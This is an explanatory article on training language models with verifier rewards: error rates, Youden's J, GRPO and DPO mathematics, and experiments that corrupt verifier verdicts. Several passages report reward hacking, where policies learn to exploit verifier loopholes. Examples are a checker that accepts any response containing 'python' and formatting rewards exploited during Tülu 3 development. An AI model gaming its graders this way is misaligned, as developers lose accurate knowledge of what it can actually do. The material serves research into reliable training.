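# Training language models on verifier feedback, and how experiments vary verifier quality

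## What a verifier is and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to solve problems, write working code or answer questions helpfully, and much of this training works by grading the model's attempts. Nobody can grade millions of attempts by hand, so software does it. A verifier is any program or model whose verdict on an output serves as a training signal.

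The term "verifier" predates reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues trained language models to judge whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and used them to choose among 100 candidate solutions written by another model. These judgments did not change the model that wrote the solutions. RLVR instead uses an automatic check to reward the model being trained, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the name RLVR to the training recipe for the language model Tülu 3, and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

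### The training loop

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of RLVR in four steps. First, the policy, which is the model in training, produces several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same prompt. Second, the verifier scores every rollout, in the simplest case with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Third, the training program compares each score with the group's average. Fourth, it adjusts the policy so that rollouts with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from the adjusted policy.

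Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the policy produces eight rollouts, three of which end in 42. A correct verifier gives those three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.375, so the update strengthens the three rollouts above it and weakens the five below it. The update depends only on the rewards, so if the verifier had also accepted a rollout ending in 43, the update would have strengthened it exactly as much as the correct ones. Gupta and Joshi likewise point out that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the widely used algorithm that makes this comparison within groups, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

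### Kinds of verifier

An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with a reference answer. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model family of the same name, describes a training run that used several verifiers, including an answer checker for mathematics. This checker cleans up the notation and then uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra library, to test whether the two expressions are equal. It can therefore match 1/2 with 0.5, which a checker that only compares strings of characters cannot do.

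A coding problem usually has more than one correct solution, so the verifier runs the program instead of comparing its text with a reference answer. A unit test for a sorting function might give it the list 3, 1, 2 and check that it returns 1, 2, 3. The Olmo 3 developers tried two rewards based on test results, one equal to the share of tests passed and the other equal to 1 only if every test passed. In both cases, the tests check the program only on the inputs they include.

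Proof checkers also execute the response, in a stricter sense. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a computer checks every step. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem its author had in mind.

A judge is a language model that grades outputs, either after special training or with only a prompt. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), the judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It serves as an answer checker, reading the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer and replying "YES" or "NO". Often there is no reference answer. For open-ended conversation, the Olmo 3 developers had a judge read the response alone and grade its quality between 0 and 1.

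Reward models also output a number, but they learn the scoring from examples. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common type learns from comparisons in which one text was preferred to another. Given two replies to a request for advice, it should give the higher number to the one that resembles the replies people chose. Other reward models learn from examples labeled right or wrong. These include the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, which *V-STaR* (2024) describes as outcome-supervised reward models that estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

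The practical handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) draws the usual contrast between these families. A program takes little compute and returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the policy can find. This contrast is fair but incomplete, because a deterministic program can be wrong in the same way every time. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), Xin found that reliability differs by 41 percentage points across widely used implementations, mostly because of how they handle blank spaces.

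### Outcome feedback and step feedback

A verifier gives outcome feedback when it issues one verdict on a whole response, and step feedback when it issues separate verdicts on the parts. Lean can supply both. A Lean proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. If a proof has five tactics and the third contains an error, the outcome verdict is a single 0, which counts against the two sound opening tactics as much as against the faulty one. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, also read Lean's error log tactic by tactic. Their scheme would give the first two tactics the score for sound steps in a failed proof. The third would receive the score for errors, as would the fourth and fifth, because they build on an invalid beginning.

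Reasoning in ordinary prose has no such log. There a process reward model, trained to score individual steps, has to do the work.

What counts as a verifier error depends on whether the developers want right answers or valid reasoning. A verifier may accept a response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. That verdict is correct if the developers want right answers, but Gupta and Joshi note that it is a false positive if they want valid reasoning.

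### Error rates, precision and Youden's J

Counting a verifier's errors requires a standard to compare its judgments against. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines this standard as a hypothetical verifier that is always right. The average reward this verifier would give is the oracle reward, which measures how good the policy really is. An actual verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative.

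The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Recall is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, so recall and the false-negative rate add up to one. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

Youden's J, which dates from a 1950 paper on medical tests, equals one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. This is the same as recall minus the false-positive rate, so J is the share of correct outputs the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts 60% of correct outputs and 60% of wrong ones has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information about correctness. If J is below 0, the verifier is more likely to accept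 a wrong output than a correct one.

Suppose a verifier with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20% grades 1,000 answers from a policy that gets 250 right. It accepts 200 of the 250 correct answers and 75 of the 750 wrong ones, so its precision is 73% (200 of 275). Later in training, the policy gets 750 of 1,000 answers right. With the same error rates, the verifier now accepts 600 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, and its precision rises to 96%.

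| Measure | How to compute it | 250 of 1,000 correct | 750 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | wrong accepted ÷ all wrong | 75/750 = 10% | 25/250 = 10% |
| False-negative rate | correct rejected ÷ all correct | 50/250 = 20% | 150/750 = 20% |
| Recall | correct accepted ÷ all correct | 80% | 80% |
| Youden's J | 1 − both error rates | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Precision | correct accepted ÷ all accepted | 200/275 = 73% | 600/625 = 96% |
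| Accuracy | right verdicts ÷ all verdicts | 875/1,000 = 87.5% | 825/1,000 = 82.5% |

Precision has risen and accuracy has fallen, although the verifier has not changed. Precision rose because there were fewer wrong answers to accept. In the notation of *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), precision equals τp / (τp + f(1 − p)), where τ is the recall, f is the false-positive rate, and p is the share of correct answers, which is a property of the policy. Accuracy fell because this verifier errs more often on correct answers than on wrong ones, and most of the answers are now correct. If the two error rates were swapped, accuracy would rise from 82.5% to 87.5%.

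J does not determine precision, even when the policy is fixed. The swapped verifier's J is still 0.7, but on the weaker policy it accepts 225 correct and 150 wrong answers, so its precision is only 60%.

The same problem arises in medical testing. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an HIV test that detects 99.7% of infections and correctly clears 98.5% of healthy people. In a general population where 0.24% carry the virus, only 13.7% of people who test positive are infected. In a group where 23.1% carry it, the figure is 95.2%. Correct answers to hard prompts are similarly rare. If only 1% of the policy's answers are correct, the verifier in the table accepts 8 correct answers and 99 wrong ones per 1,000, so more than nine in ten rewards go to wrong answers. Even then, a correct answer is eight times as likely as a wrong one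 to earn a reward.

The share of rejected answers that are actually wrong also changes, from 93% on the weaker policy in the example to 60% on the stronger one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tracks this share alongside the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because a verifier's rejections can be reliable even when its acceptances are not.

Some papers report balanced accuracy, which averages the verifier's success rates on correct and on wrong outputs. It equals (1 + J)/2, so unlike ordinary accuracy it does not change with the policy's success rate, and it is 85% in both columns of the table. A reward model outputs a score, which can be turned into a verdict by accepting everything above a chosen threshold. Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, notes that one way to choose the threshold is to maximise J. Benchmarks for reward models commonly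 set no threshold. The two that *Aletheia* (2026) draws on measure how often the model scores the better of two responses higher, a figure that cannot be converted into false-positive and false-negative rates.

The table holds the error rates fixed to make the arithmetic easy to follow, but a real verifier's error rates can change with the model it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models grade solutions without a reference answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions from the fairly weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, a false-positive rate of 83%. The researchers' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves in ways a grader notices, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

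*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models and found that strong solvers, when used as verifiers, were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family.

An error rate therefore describes a verifier together with a source of answers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that false acceptances must be measured on the generator's own mistakes, since a verifier can do very well on errors from other sources but not on these. It is less clear how far this applies to verifiers that have a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis for them, because most of the evidence comes from verifiers that have no reference answer and are used outside training.

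### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two verifiers with the same error rates can have very different effects on training, because the policy can learn patterns in the errors. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, not on anything else about the prompt or output. A verifier that flips each verdict with 10% probability makes random errors, so its error rates stay the same however the policy's behaviour changes.

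A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or output, as when a checker rejects every correct answer written as a fraction. The verifier's error rates can then drift during training, since the policy may learn to write decimals instead.

An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can learn to produce. In the crudest example from the experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the verifier accepts any response containing the word "python". Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends partly on the policy, and one model may find a loophole that another never does. Not every systematic false positive becomes more common during training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak test suites kept rewarding wrong programs, but training did not increase the share of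 such programs.

A deterministic checker makes no random errors. It always returns the same verdict on the same text, so each of its mistakes has a cause in that text. Treating errors as random is a modelling assumption that makes the mathematics tractable and experiments easy to set up. How well it approximates real mistakes is an empirical question.

### Assuming, measuring or varying verifier quality

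Researchers who train a model on a verifier's verdicts can treat the verifier's quality in three ways. The simplest is to assume the verifier is perfect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives "absence of reward model error" as the key advantage of RLVR, but then acknowledges one failure mode, solutions that pass verification without being correct. These are false positives, so the verifier it describes is not perfect.

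Other papers measure the verifier's errors. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to write a checking program for each theorem, then audited the verdicts on 177 outputs of the trained models, 101 accepted and 76 rejected. One author judged each output independently, and no case traced back to a faulty checking program. The trained models' outputs are the right ones to test, but the sample is small. Even if all 101 acceptances were correct, the true share of wrong acceptances could still be about 3%. An audit of accepted outputs also estimates precision, which changes as the policy improves, as the table shows.

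Neither approach shows how a better or worse verifier would have changed the trained model. Testing that requires varying the verifier while holding the rest of the training constant. One way is to swap real verifiers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with a rule-based checker and with two different language models as verifiers. It also measured agreement on a set of 168 test cases, where the large model GPT-OSS-120B reached 95%. That set does not allow a neutral comparison, because it was built from cases in which the rule-based checker and another judge disagreed. Real verifiers also differ in many ways at once, so a gap between the trained models does not show which kind of error caused it.

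The alternative is to start from a trusted checker and corrupt its verdicts on purpose. Rad and colleagues vary J by flipping verdicts at chosen rates, and Egashira and colleagues change the pattern of the errors. This isolates the effect of verifier errors, but the errors are artificial. The method also only works for tasks where correct verdicts are easy to obtain, which is why Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers.

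## How verdicts become updates in reinforcement learning, and what random errors do

The training program converts all the verdicts for a prompt into advantages before updating the policy. A rollout's advantage measures how far its reward is above or below a baseline, and it sets the direction and size of that rollout's effect on the policy. GRPO computes the baseline from the rewards of all the rollouts for the prompt, so one mistaken verdict also changes the other rollouts' advantages.

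### One GRPO update in numbers

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, two of them correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. GRPO subtracts their mean, 0.25, which leaves +0.75 for each correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then divides by their standard deviation, 0.43, which gives advantages of +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one.

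The program also computes the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, which is the direction to move the model's parameters to make that text more likely. It multiplies each gradient by the rollout's advantage, averages the eight products and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction of the average. The learning rate, η, scales this distance.

GRPO gives more weight to each answer with the rarer outcome. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a share p of the answers earns a reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each unrewarded one has −√(p/(1 − p)). If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If six are correct, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73.

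If the verifier accepts one of the six wrong answers, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and all three accepted answers get +1.29, so the update strengthens the correct ones less than before. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two correct answers, that answer gets −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, and the other correct answer gets +2.65.

| Verdicts on the group | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
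|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | +1.73 (two answers) | none | none | −0.58 (six) |
| One wrong answer accepted | +1.29 (two) | none | +1.29 (one) | −0.77 (five) |
| One correct answer rejected | +2.65 (one) | −0.38 (one) | none | −0.38 (six) |

The advantages of the two correct answers add up to 3.46 without errors, 2.58 after the false positive and 2.27 after the false negative, so a single false negative lowers the total slightly more in this group. But the group has six wrong answers that the verifier could accept and only two correct ones it could reject, so at equal error rates false positives would be three times as common.

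If the verifier rejects both correct answers, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. The group also contributes nothing if the verifier accepts all eight answers.

### What Dr. GRPO, clipping and the KL penalty change

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the error-free group are +0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is largest when half the group succeeds, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves. Dr. GRPO removes that extra weight, and it also drops a division by the length of the response.

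The choice between standard GRPO and Dr. GRPO may matter little in short runs. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Dr. GRPO finished 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points ahead of standard GRPO in two runs, about as much as two runs of the same method differed from each other.

Clipping matters when the program takes several update steps on the same batch of rollouts, as it often does because generating them takes a lot of compute. After the first step, the policy differs slightly from the model that generated the rollouts. To correct for this, the program multiplies each advantage by a ratio, the probability of the text under the current policy divided by its probability when it was generated. Clipping limits how much moving this ratio far from 1 can improve the training objective.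 With a typical limit of 0.2, a rollout with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

Hou tested the effect of clipping by using each batch for 32 consecutive steps. With clipping, two runs reached 53.8% and 52.1% accuracy, close to the 52.6% of a run that always used fresh rollouts. With the ratio but no clipping, the corresponding runs reached 48.0% and 46.3%.

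The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the policy can move from a reference model, usually the model before this training began. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The objective subtracts β times the divergence between policy and reference, so a larger β pulls the policy back more strongly, and β = 0 removes the penalty. One reason to keep the penalty is that a weak one leaves the policy free to exploit the verifier. Mroueh notes that this happened during the development of Tülu 3, with rewards for obeying formatting constraints.

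Clipping and the KL penalty work the same way whether a verdict is right or wrong. But the penalty determines whether random errors only slow training or lower the model's final performance.

### Random errors multiply the signal by J

Let f be the verifier's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, and suppose its errors are random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of f, and a correct answer earns 1 − n. The difference is 1 − n − f, which is Youden's J. If r is the true reward (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), a single formula covers both cases:

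average noisy reward = f + J · r

The mean over the group has the same form, f + J · r̄, where r̄ is the share of correct answers in the group. Subtracting the mean removes f and leaves

average noisy reward − group mean = J · (r − r̄)

The term in brackets is the signal that a perfect verifier would give, so random errors multiply this signal by J.

The earlier verifier, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, has a J of 0.7. In the group with two correct answers out of eight, a correct answer receives 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the average group mean is 0.275. Subtracting this mean gives +0.525 for a correct answer and −0.175 for a wrong one, exactly 0.7 times the error-free values of +0.75 and −0.25.

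These are averages over many groups. In any single group, each reward is still 0 or 1, and an error can send that group's update in the wrong direction. Over thousands of groups, such errors largely cancel out. If J is positive, the combined update points the same way as with a perfect verifier but is weaker.

The result is exact for Dr. GRPO. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds another factor because errors change the spread of the rewards as well as their mean. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) proves that errors multiply the average gradient by J · σ_true/σ, where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ that of the noisy ones. In the example, this product is 0.68, close to J.

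On a hard prompt, where only 1% of the policy's answers are correct, the same verifier reduces the factor to 0.23. A perfect verifier would produce almost no spread in the rewards there, so dividing by the standard deviation would greatly enlarge the advantage of the rare correct answer. False positives increase the spread, which removes most of that enlargement. The theorem uses the standard deviation over all the answers the policy might give, so it describes very large groups. In a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of at most +2.65, and the factor is about 0.62.

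Hou concludes instead that GRPO's normalisation cancels J exactly and leaves only some extra randomness. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel J if errors multiplied every reward by J. But random errors shrink only the average difference between correct and wrong answers. Each reward is still 0 or 1, so the standard deviation does not shrink by the same factor. Hou adds that Adam, the optimiser that sets the size of each step, also cancels any rescaling of the gradient. But Adam responds to the gradient's total size, including its random part, which the errors do not reduce. In Hou's experiment, two runs with 10% of verdicts flipped, which makes J equal to 0.8, kept 91% and 106% of the normal improvement, a spread too wide to rule out a modest loss.

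Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the effect of errors depend on whether they occur together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that two kinds of noise can produce the same average rewards but different average advantages, and that clipping further complicates the scaling.

### Learning, drift or collapse

The scaling by J describes a single update. To see where thousands of updates lead, Rad and colleagues follow w, the probability that the policy answers a given prompt wrongly. They assume random errors, fresh rollouts for every update, small steps and, at first, no KL penalty. In the simplest version of their model, the probability changes during training according to

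dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w² (1 − w)²

The left side is the rate of change of w, where t counts training steps. On the right, J/σ is the average advantage of a correct answer minus that of a wrong one.

The product w(1 − w) appears once because an update depends on the contrast between correct and wrong answers, which is small when nearly all answers are of one kind. It appears again because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when the parameters change. With a perfect verifier, learning is therefore fastest on prompts that the policy gets right about half the time.

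Every factor except J is positive as long as w lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, w falls towards 0 and the policy learns to answer correctly.
- If J is 0, w has no tendency to rise or fall, although chance differences between small groups still make it wander.
- If J is below 0, w rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew.

According to this equation, even a very poor verifier can eventually train a policy to near-perfect accuracy on the prompt. For example, a verifier that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects 50% of correct ones has a J of 0.1, which is enough. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how quickly the policy learns but not where it ends up. The equation also allows the error rates to change during training, in which case the current J determines the current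 direction of learning.

#### How long the delay is

Rad and colleagues offer a rule of thumb that training with a verifier whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The rule is exact for Dr. GRPO, because σ drops out of the equation and J only rescales time. For GRPO it is approximate, and late in training it can greatly underestimate the number of steps needed.

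If the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so removing nine-tenths of the remaining mistakes takes ten times as much training. If it never rejects them, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t², and the same improvement takes only about three times as much. The difference again comes from dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards. When the policy is almost perfect and the verifier accepts every correct answer, nearly all rewards are 1, so σ is tiny and dividing by it enlarges the few differences that remain. False negatives keep adding 0s, so σ never becomes small.

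#### What the policy must already be able to do

The equation also has a resting point at w = 1, where the policy never produces a correct answer to the prompt. The update then has no correct answers to strengthen, however good the verifier is. Rad and colleagues therefore assume that the policy samples a correct answer at least occasionally.

In Hou's experiments, the untrained model solved 0.08% of the problems when the prompt contained no worked examples. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group fail 99.4% of the time, and Hou estimated that a run of 6,400 groups would contain only about 40 with anything to learn from. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3%, high enough for about 80% of groups to contain both correct and wrong answers.

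A verifier with random false positives would accept some answers even in a group where all eight are wrong. The resulting update only shifts probability at random from some wrong answers to others.

#### Several ways to be right or wrong

A fuller version of the model groups the answers to a prompt by the approach they take. If J is positive, the correct approach that was most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct ones. The wrong approaches become more evenly spread, which slows their elimination. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern with a perfect verifier, so in this model the loss of alternative correct approaches comes from GRPO, not from verifier errors.

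Real verifiers' errors are not purely random, which limits how directly the theory applies. The weak test suites in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* still had a positive J, so the theory predicted, correctly, that training would not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. It also predicted that this share would gradually fall to zero, but the share fell in only one of three model families. It stayed flat in the other two, even when training ran twice as long.

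### The code-generation experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. Unit tests supplied the trusted verdicts, which the researchers then corrupted at chosen rates. They used eight rollouts per group, kept clipping, and set the KL penalty to zero. They repeated each configuration five times, and every run lasted 1,410 steps, or two passes through the training problems.

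Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

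The results matched the predicted directions. The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and collapsed when J was negative. Higher values of J brought larger gains.

The equation fits the speed of the collapse less well. A verifier with a J of −0.1 is only slightly misleading, and at the model's initial accuracy the equation implies a change more than ten times slower than the improvement under a perfect verifier. Yet accuracy fell almost to zero in the time it took to rise eight points under the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a failing model may write longer responses, and their software gives a reward of 0 to any response over the length limit. Some of those responses would have been correct, so the effective J may have been lower than the one they set.

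The experiments also do not test the claim about fate. The runs with lower J were still behind after 1,410 steps, as one would expect whether or not they would later catch up. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on final accuracy.

#### Why false positives cost more at the same J

The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ only in the kind of error. The policy gained 3.2 points with the verifier that missed 70% of correct programs and 1.8 points with the one that accepted 70% of wrong programs, so J alone does not determine how fast the policy learns.

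Rad and colleagues say that this result supports their convergence rates, but under those rates the verifier without false negatives should have done better, and it did worse. The rates describe a policy that is already close to perfect, whereas the policy in this experiment was wrong about 87% of the time.

At that stage their main equation does give the right order. With false negatives only, the verifier accepts few programs, all of them correct. The rewards therefore have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the signal. With false positives only, the verifier accepts nearly three-quarters of all programs, and about five in six of these are wrong. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts that initial learning is 2.3 times faster with false negatives only than with false positives only. The ratio falls to about 1.25 in groups of eight,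 because the stricter verifier rejects all eight programs in most groups and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same ordering with much weaker noise. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained using GRPO with clean rewards averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks. The score was 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives, averaged over three runs each. Both noisy verifiers have a J of 0.9.

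The convergence rates imply that false negatives should become more harmful than false positives once the policy is nearly always right, because the verifier then has few wrong answers to accept and many correct ones to reject. None of these experiments reached that stage.

### When a delay becomes a permanent loss

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower the accuracy the policy converges to, "regardless of training duration". This appears to contradict the claim that errors affect "rate, not fate". Their theorem assumes a positive J and a KL penalty of fixed strength.

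The proof builds on a result for perfect verifiers. Mroueh treats each round of training as a complete optimisation, which finds the policy with the best balance between the advantages computed in the previous round and the KL penalty. The accuracy on a prompt after the next round is then

p_next = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β · σ_true)))

Here p₀ is the accuracy of the reference model, and σ_true depends on the current accuracy. (The full formula adds a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero.) Applying the formula repeatedly gives the accuracy over the course of training, which settles where p_next equals the current accuracy.

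For a noisy verifier, El Mansouri and colleagues replace 1/(β · σ_true) with J/(β · σ). They show that J/σ is always smaller than 1/σ_true, so the next accuracy is always lower than with a perfect verifier. From this they conclude that the final accuracy is also lower, though still higher than the reference model's.

When the penalty is strong, however, the formula can have several resting points. The inequality guarantees that the lowest and highest of them both move down, but it does not determine which one a particular run reaches.

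To see how large the effect can be, suppose the reference model answers correctly 25% of the time and β is 1, which is a strong penalty. Applying the formula repeatedly raises accuracy to 81% with a perfect verifier, but accuracy levels off at 57% if the verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%.

#### Why the two results are compatible

The disagreement over whether random errors only slow training or also lower final accuracy comes from the KL penalty. Verifier feedback pushes the policy towards correct answers, and random errors weaken this push. Without a penalty, nothing opposes the push, so the policy keeps improving and only needs more time. With a penalty, the policy moves away from the reference model until the pull back equals the push. A weaker push reaches this balance closer to the reference model, at a lower accuracy, and longer training does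 not help because the policy has stopped moving.

The equivalence is exact in Dr. GRPO if J is the same for all prompts. The policy that maximises J × accuracy − β × divergence also maximises accuracy − (β/J) × divergence. A verifier with a J of 0.5 therefore has the same final effect as a perfect verifier with twice the KL penalty. A developer who knew J could restore the original balance by multiplying β by J.

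Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a KL penalty to their own equation. The sharp change at J = 0 disappears, and the policy settles at an intermediate accuracy instead of moving to perfect accuracy or total failure. Its final accuracy is higher than its starting accuracy if J is positive, the same if J is zero, and lower if J is negative. For a positive J, the final accuracy approaches 100% as β approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi also reconcile the two papers this way.

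| | Rad and colleagues, main result | El Mansouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | random | random |
| J | any value | above 0 |
| KL penalty | none | fixed, above zero |
| Each round of training | one small step | full optimisation |
| Effect of errors when J is positive | slower learning | lower final accuracy |

#### What the theorem does not explain

The theorem shows that there is a loss, but not that it is large. In their experiments, El Mansouri and colleagues set β to 0.01. With that value, the example above gives a final accuracy of more than 99.99% for both verifiers, and the permanent loss is too small to measure. Yet their models lost 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points when the researchers corrupted the rewards without correction.

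Most of that loss must have another cause. The fixed training budget is a likely one, since each run stopped after ten passes through the data, when a policy that learns more slowly would be further behind. The lack of clipping in the main experiments also contributed. In a separate 50-step test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding standard clipping raised accuracy under noisy rewards from 51.3% to 57.0%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

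With a fixed compute budget, a long enough delay looks the same as a permanent loss, because training ends before the policy catches up. To tell them apart, researchers would have to continue the noisy runs until accuracy stopped rising, once with a KL penalty and once without. Neither paper reports this experiment.

Both analyses also assume that the errors are random. If the policy can exploit the errors, a favourable J at the start of training does not guarantee a good result.

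## Preference optimisation on pairs chosen by a verifier

GRPO converts a group's verdicts into advantages, but developers can also use the verdicts to pair an answer the verifier accepted with one it rejected for the same prompt. The usual training method for such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to learn from human preferences. DPO makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

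If two of eight answers are correct, a perfect verifier allows 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If a verifier accepts or rejects all eight, there are no pairs and the prompt provides no training signal, as in GRPO.

### The DPO loss

Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one (the letters stand for "winner" and "loser"). Training adjusts the policy to minimise

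loss = −log sigmoid(β · Δ)

Δ = log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

- π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y in response to x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, usually the policy before training.
- Δ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer.
- The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number z into a probability.
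- β controls how far the policy moves from the reference model, like the strength of the KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

The sigmoid in the DPO loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which converts the difference between two items' scores into the probability that one item beats the other. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the loss from this model and notes that pairs of correct and incorrect answers fit it.

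At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so Δ is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the ratio of their probabilities quadruples, so Δ is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63.

Each update pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight of β · sigmoid(−β · Δ). The weight shrinks as the margin Δ grows, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy does not yet rank as labelled. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the rejected answer falls faster.

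### Two recipes from 2024

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on the roughly 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and an answer checker accepted those whose final answer exactly matched the reference. In case the model had found no correct solution, the researchers added a human-written one to the accepted set. They then formed ten pairs per problem. After training on 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, the new model wrote the solutions for the next round.

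To stop preferred solutions from becoming less likely, they added a term to the loss: −α · log π(y_w | x) / |y_w|, where |y_w| is the length of the preferred solution and α is the term's weight, which they set to 1. One round of plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, which was below the 63.5% from ordinary training on the human-written solutions. Training on the same pairs with the extra term raised accuracy to 73.1%.

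Three more rounds raised accuracy to 78.0%, then 81.1%, then 81.6%. Fresh solutions helped more than extra pairs, since doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after a second round. Three rounds also raised accuracy from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. A guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so some preferred solutions in the science data may have reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

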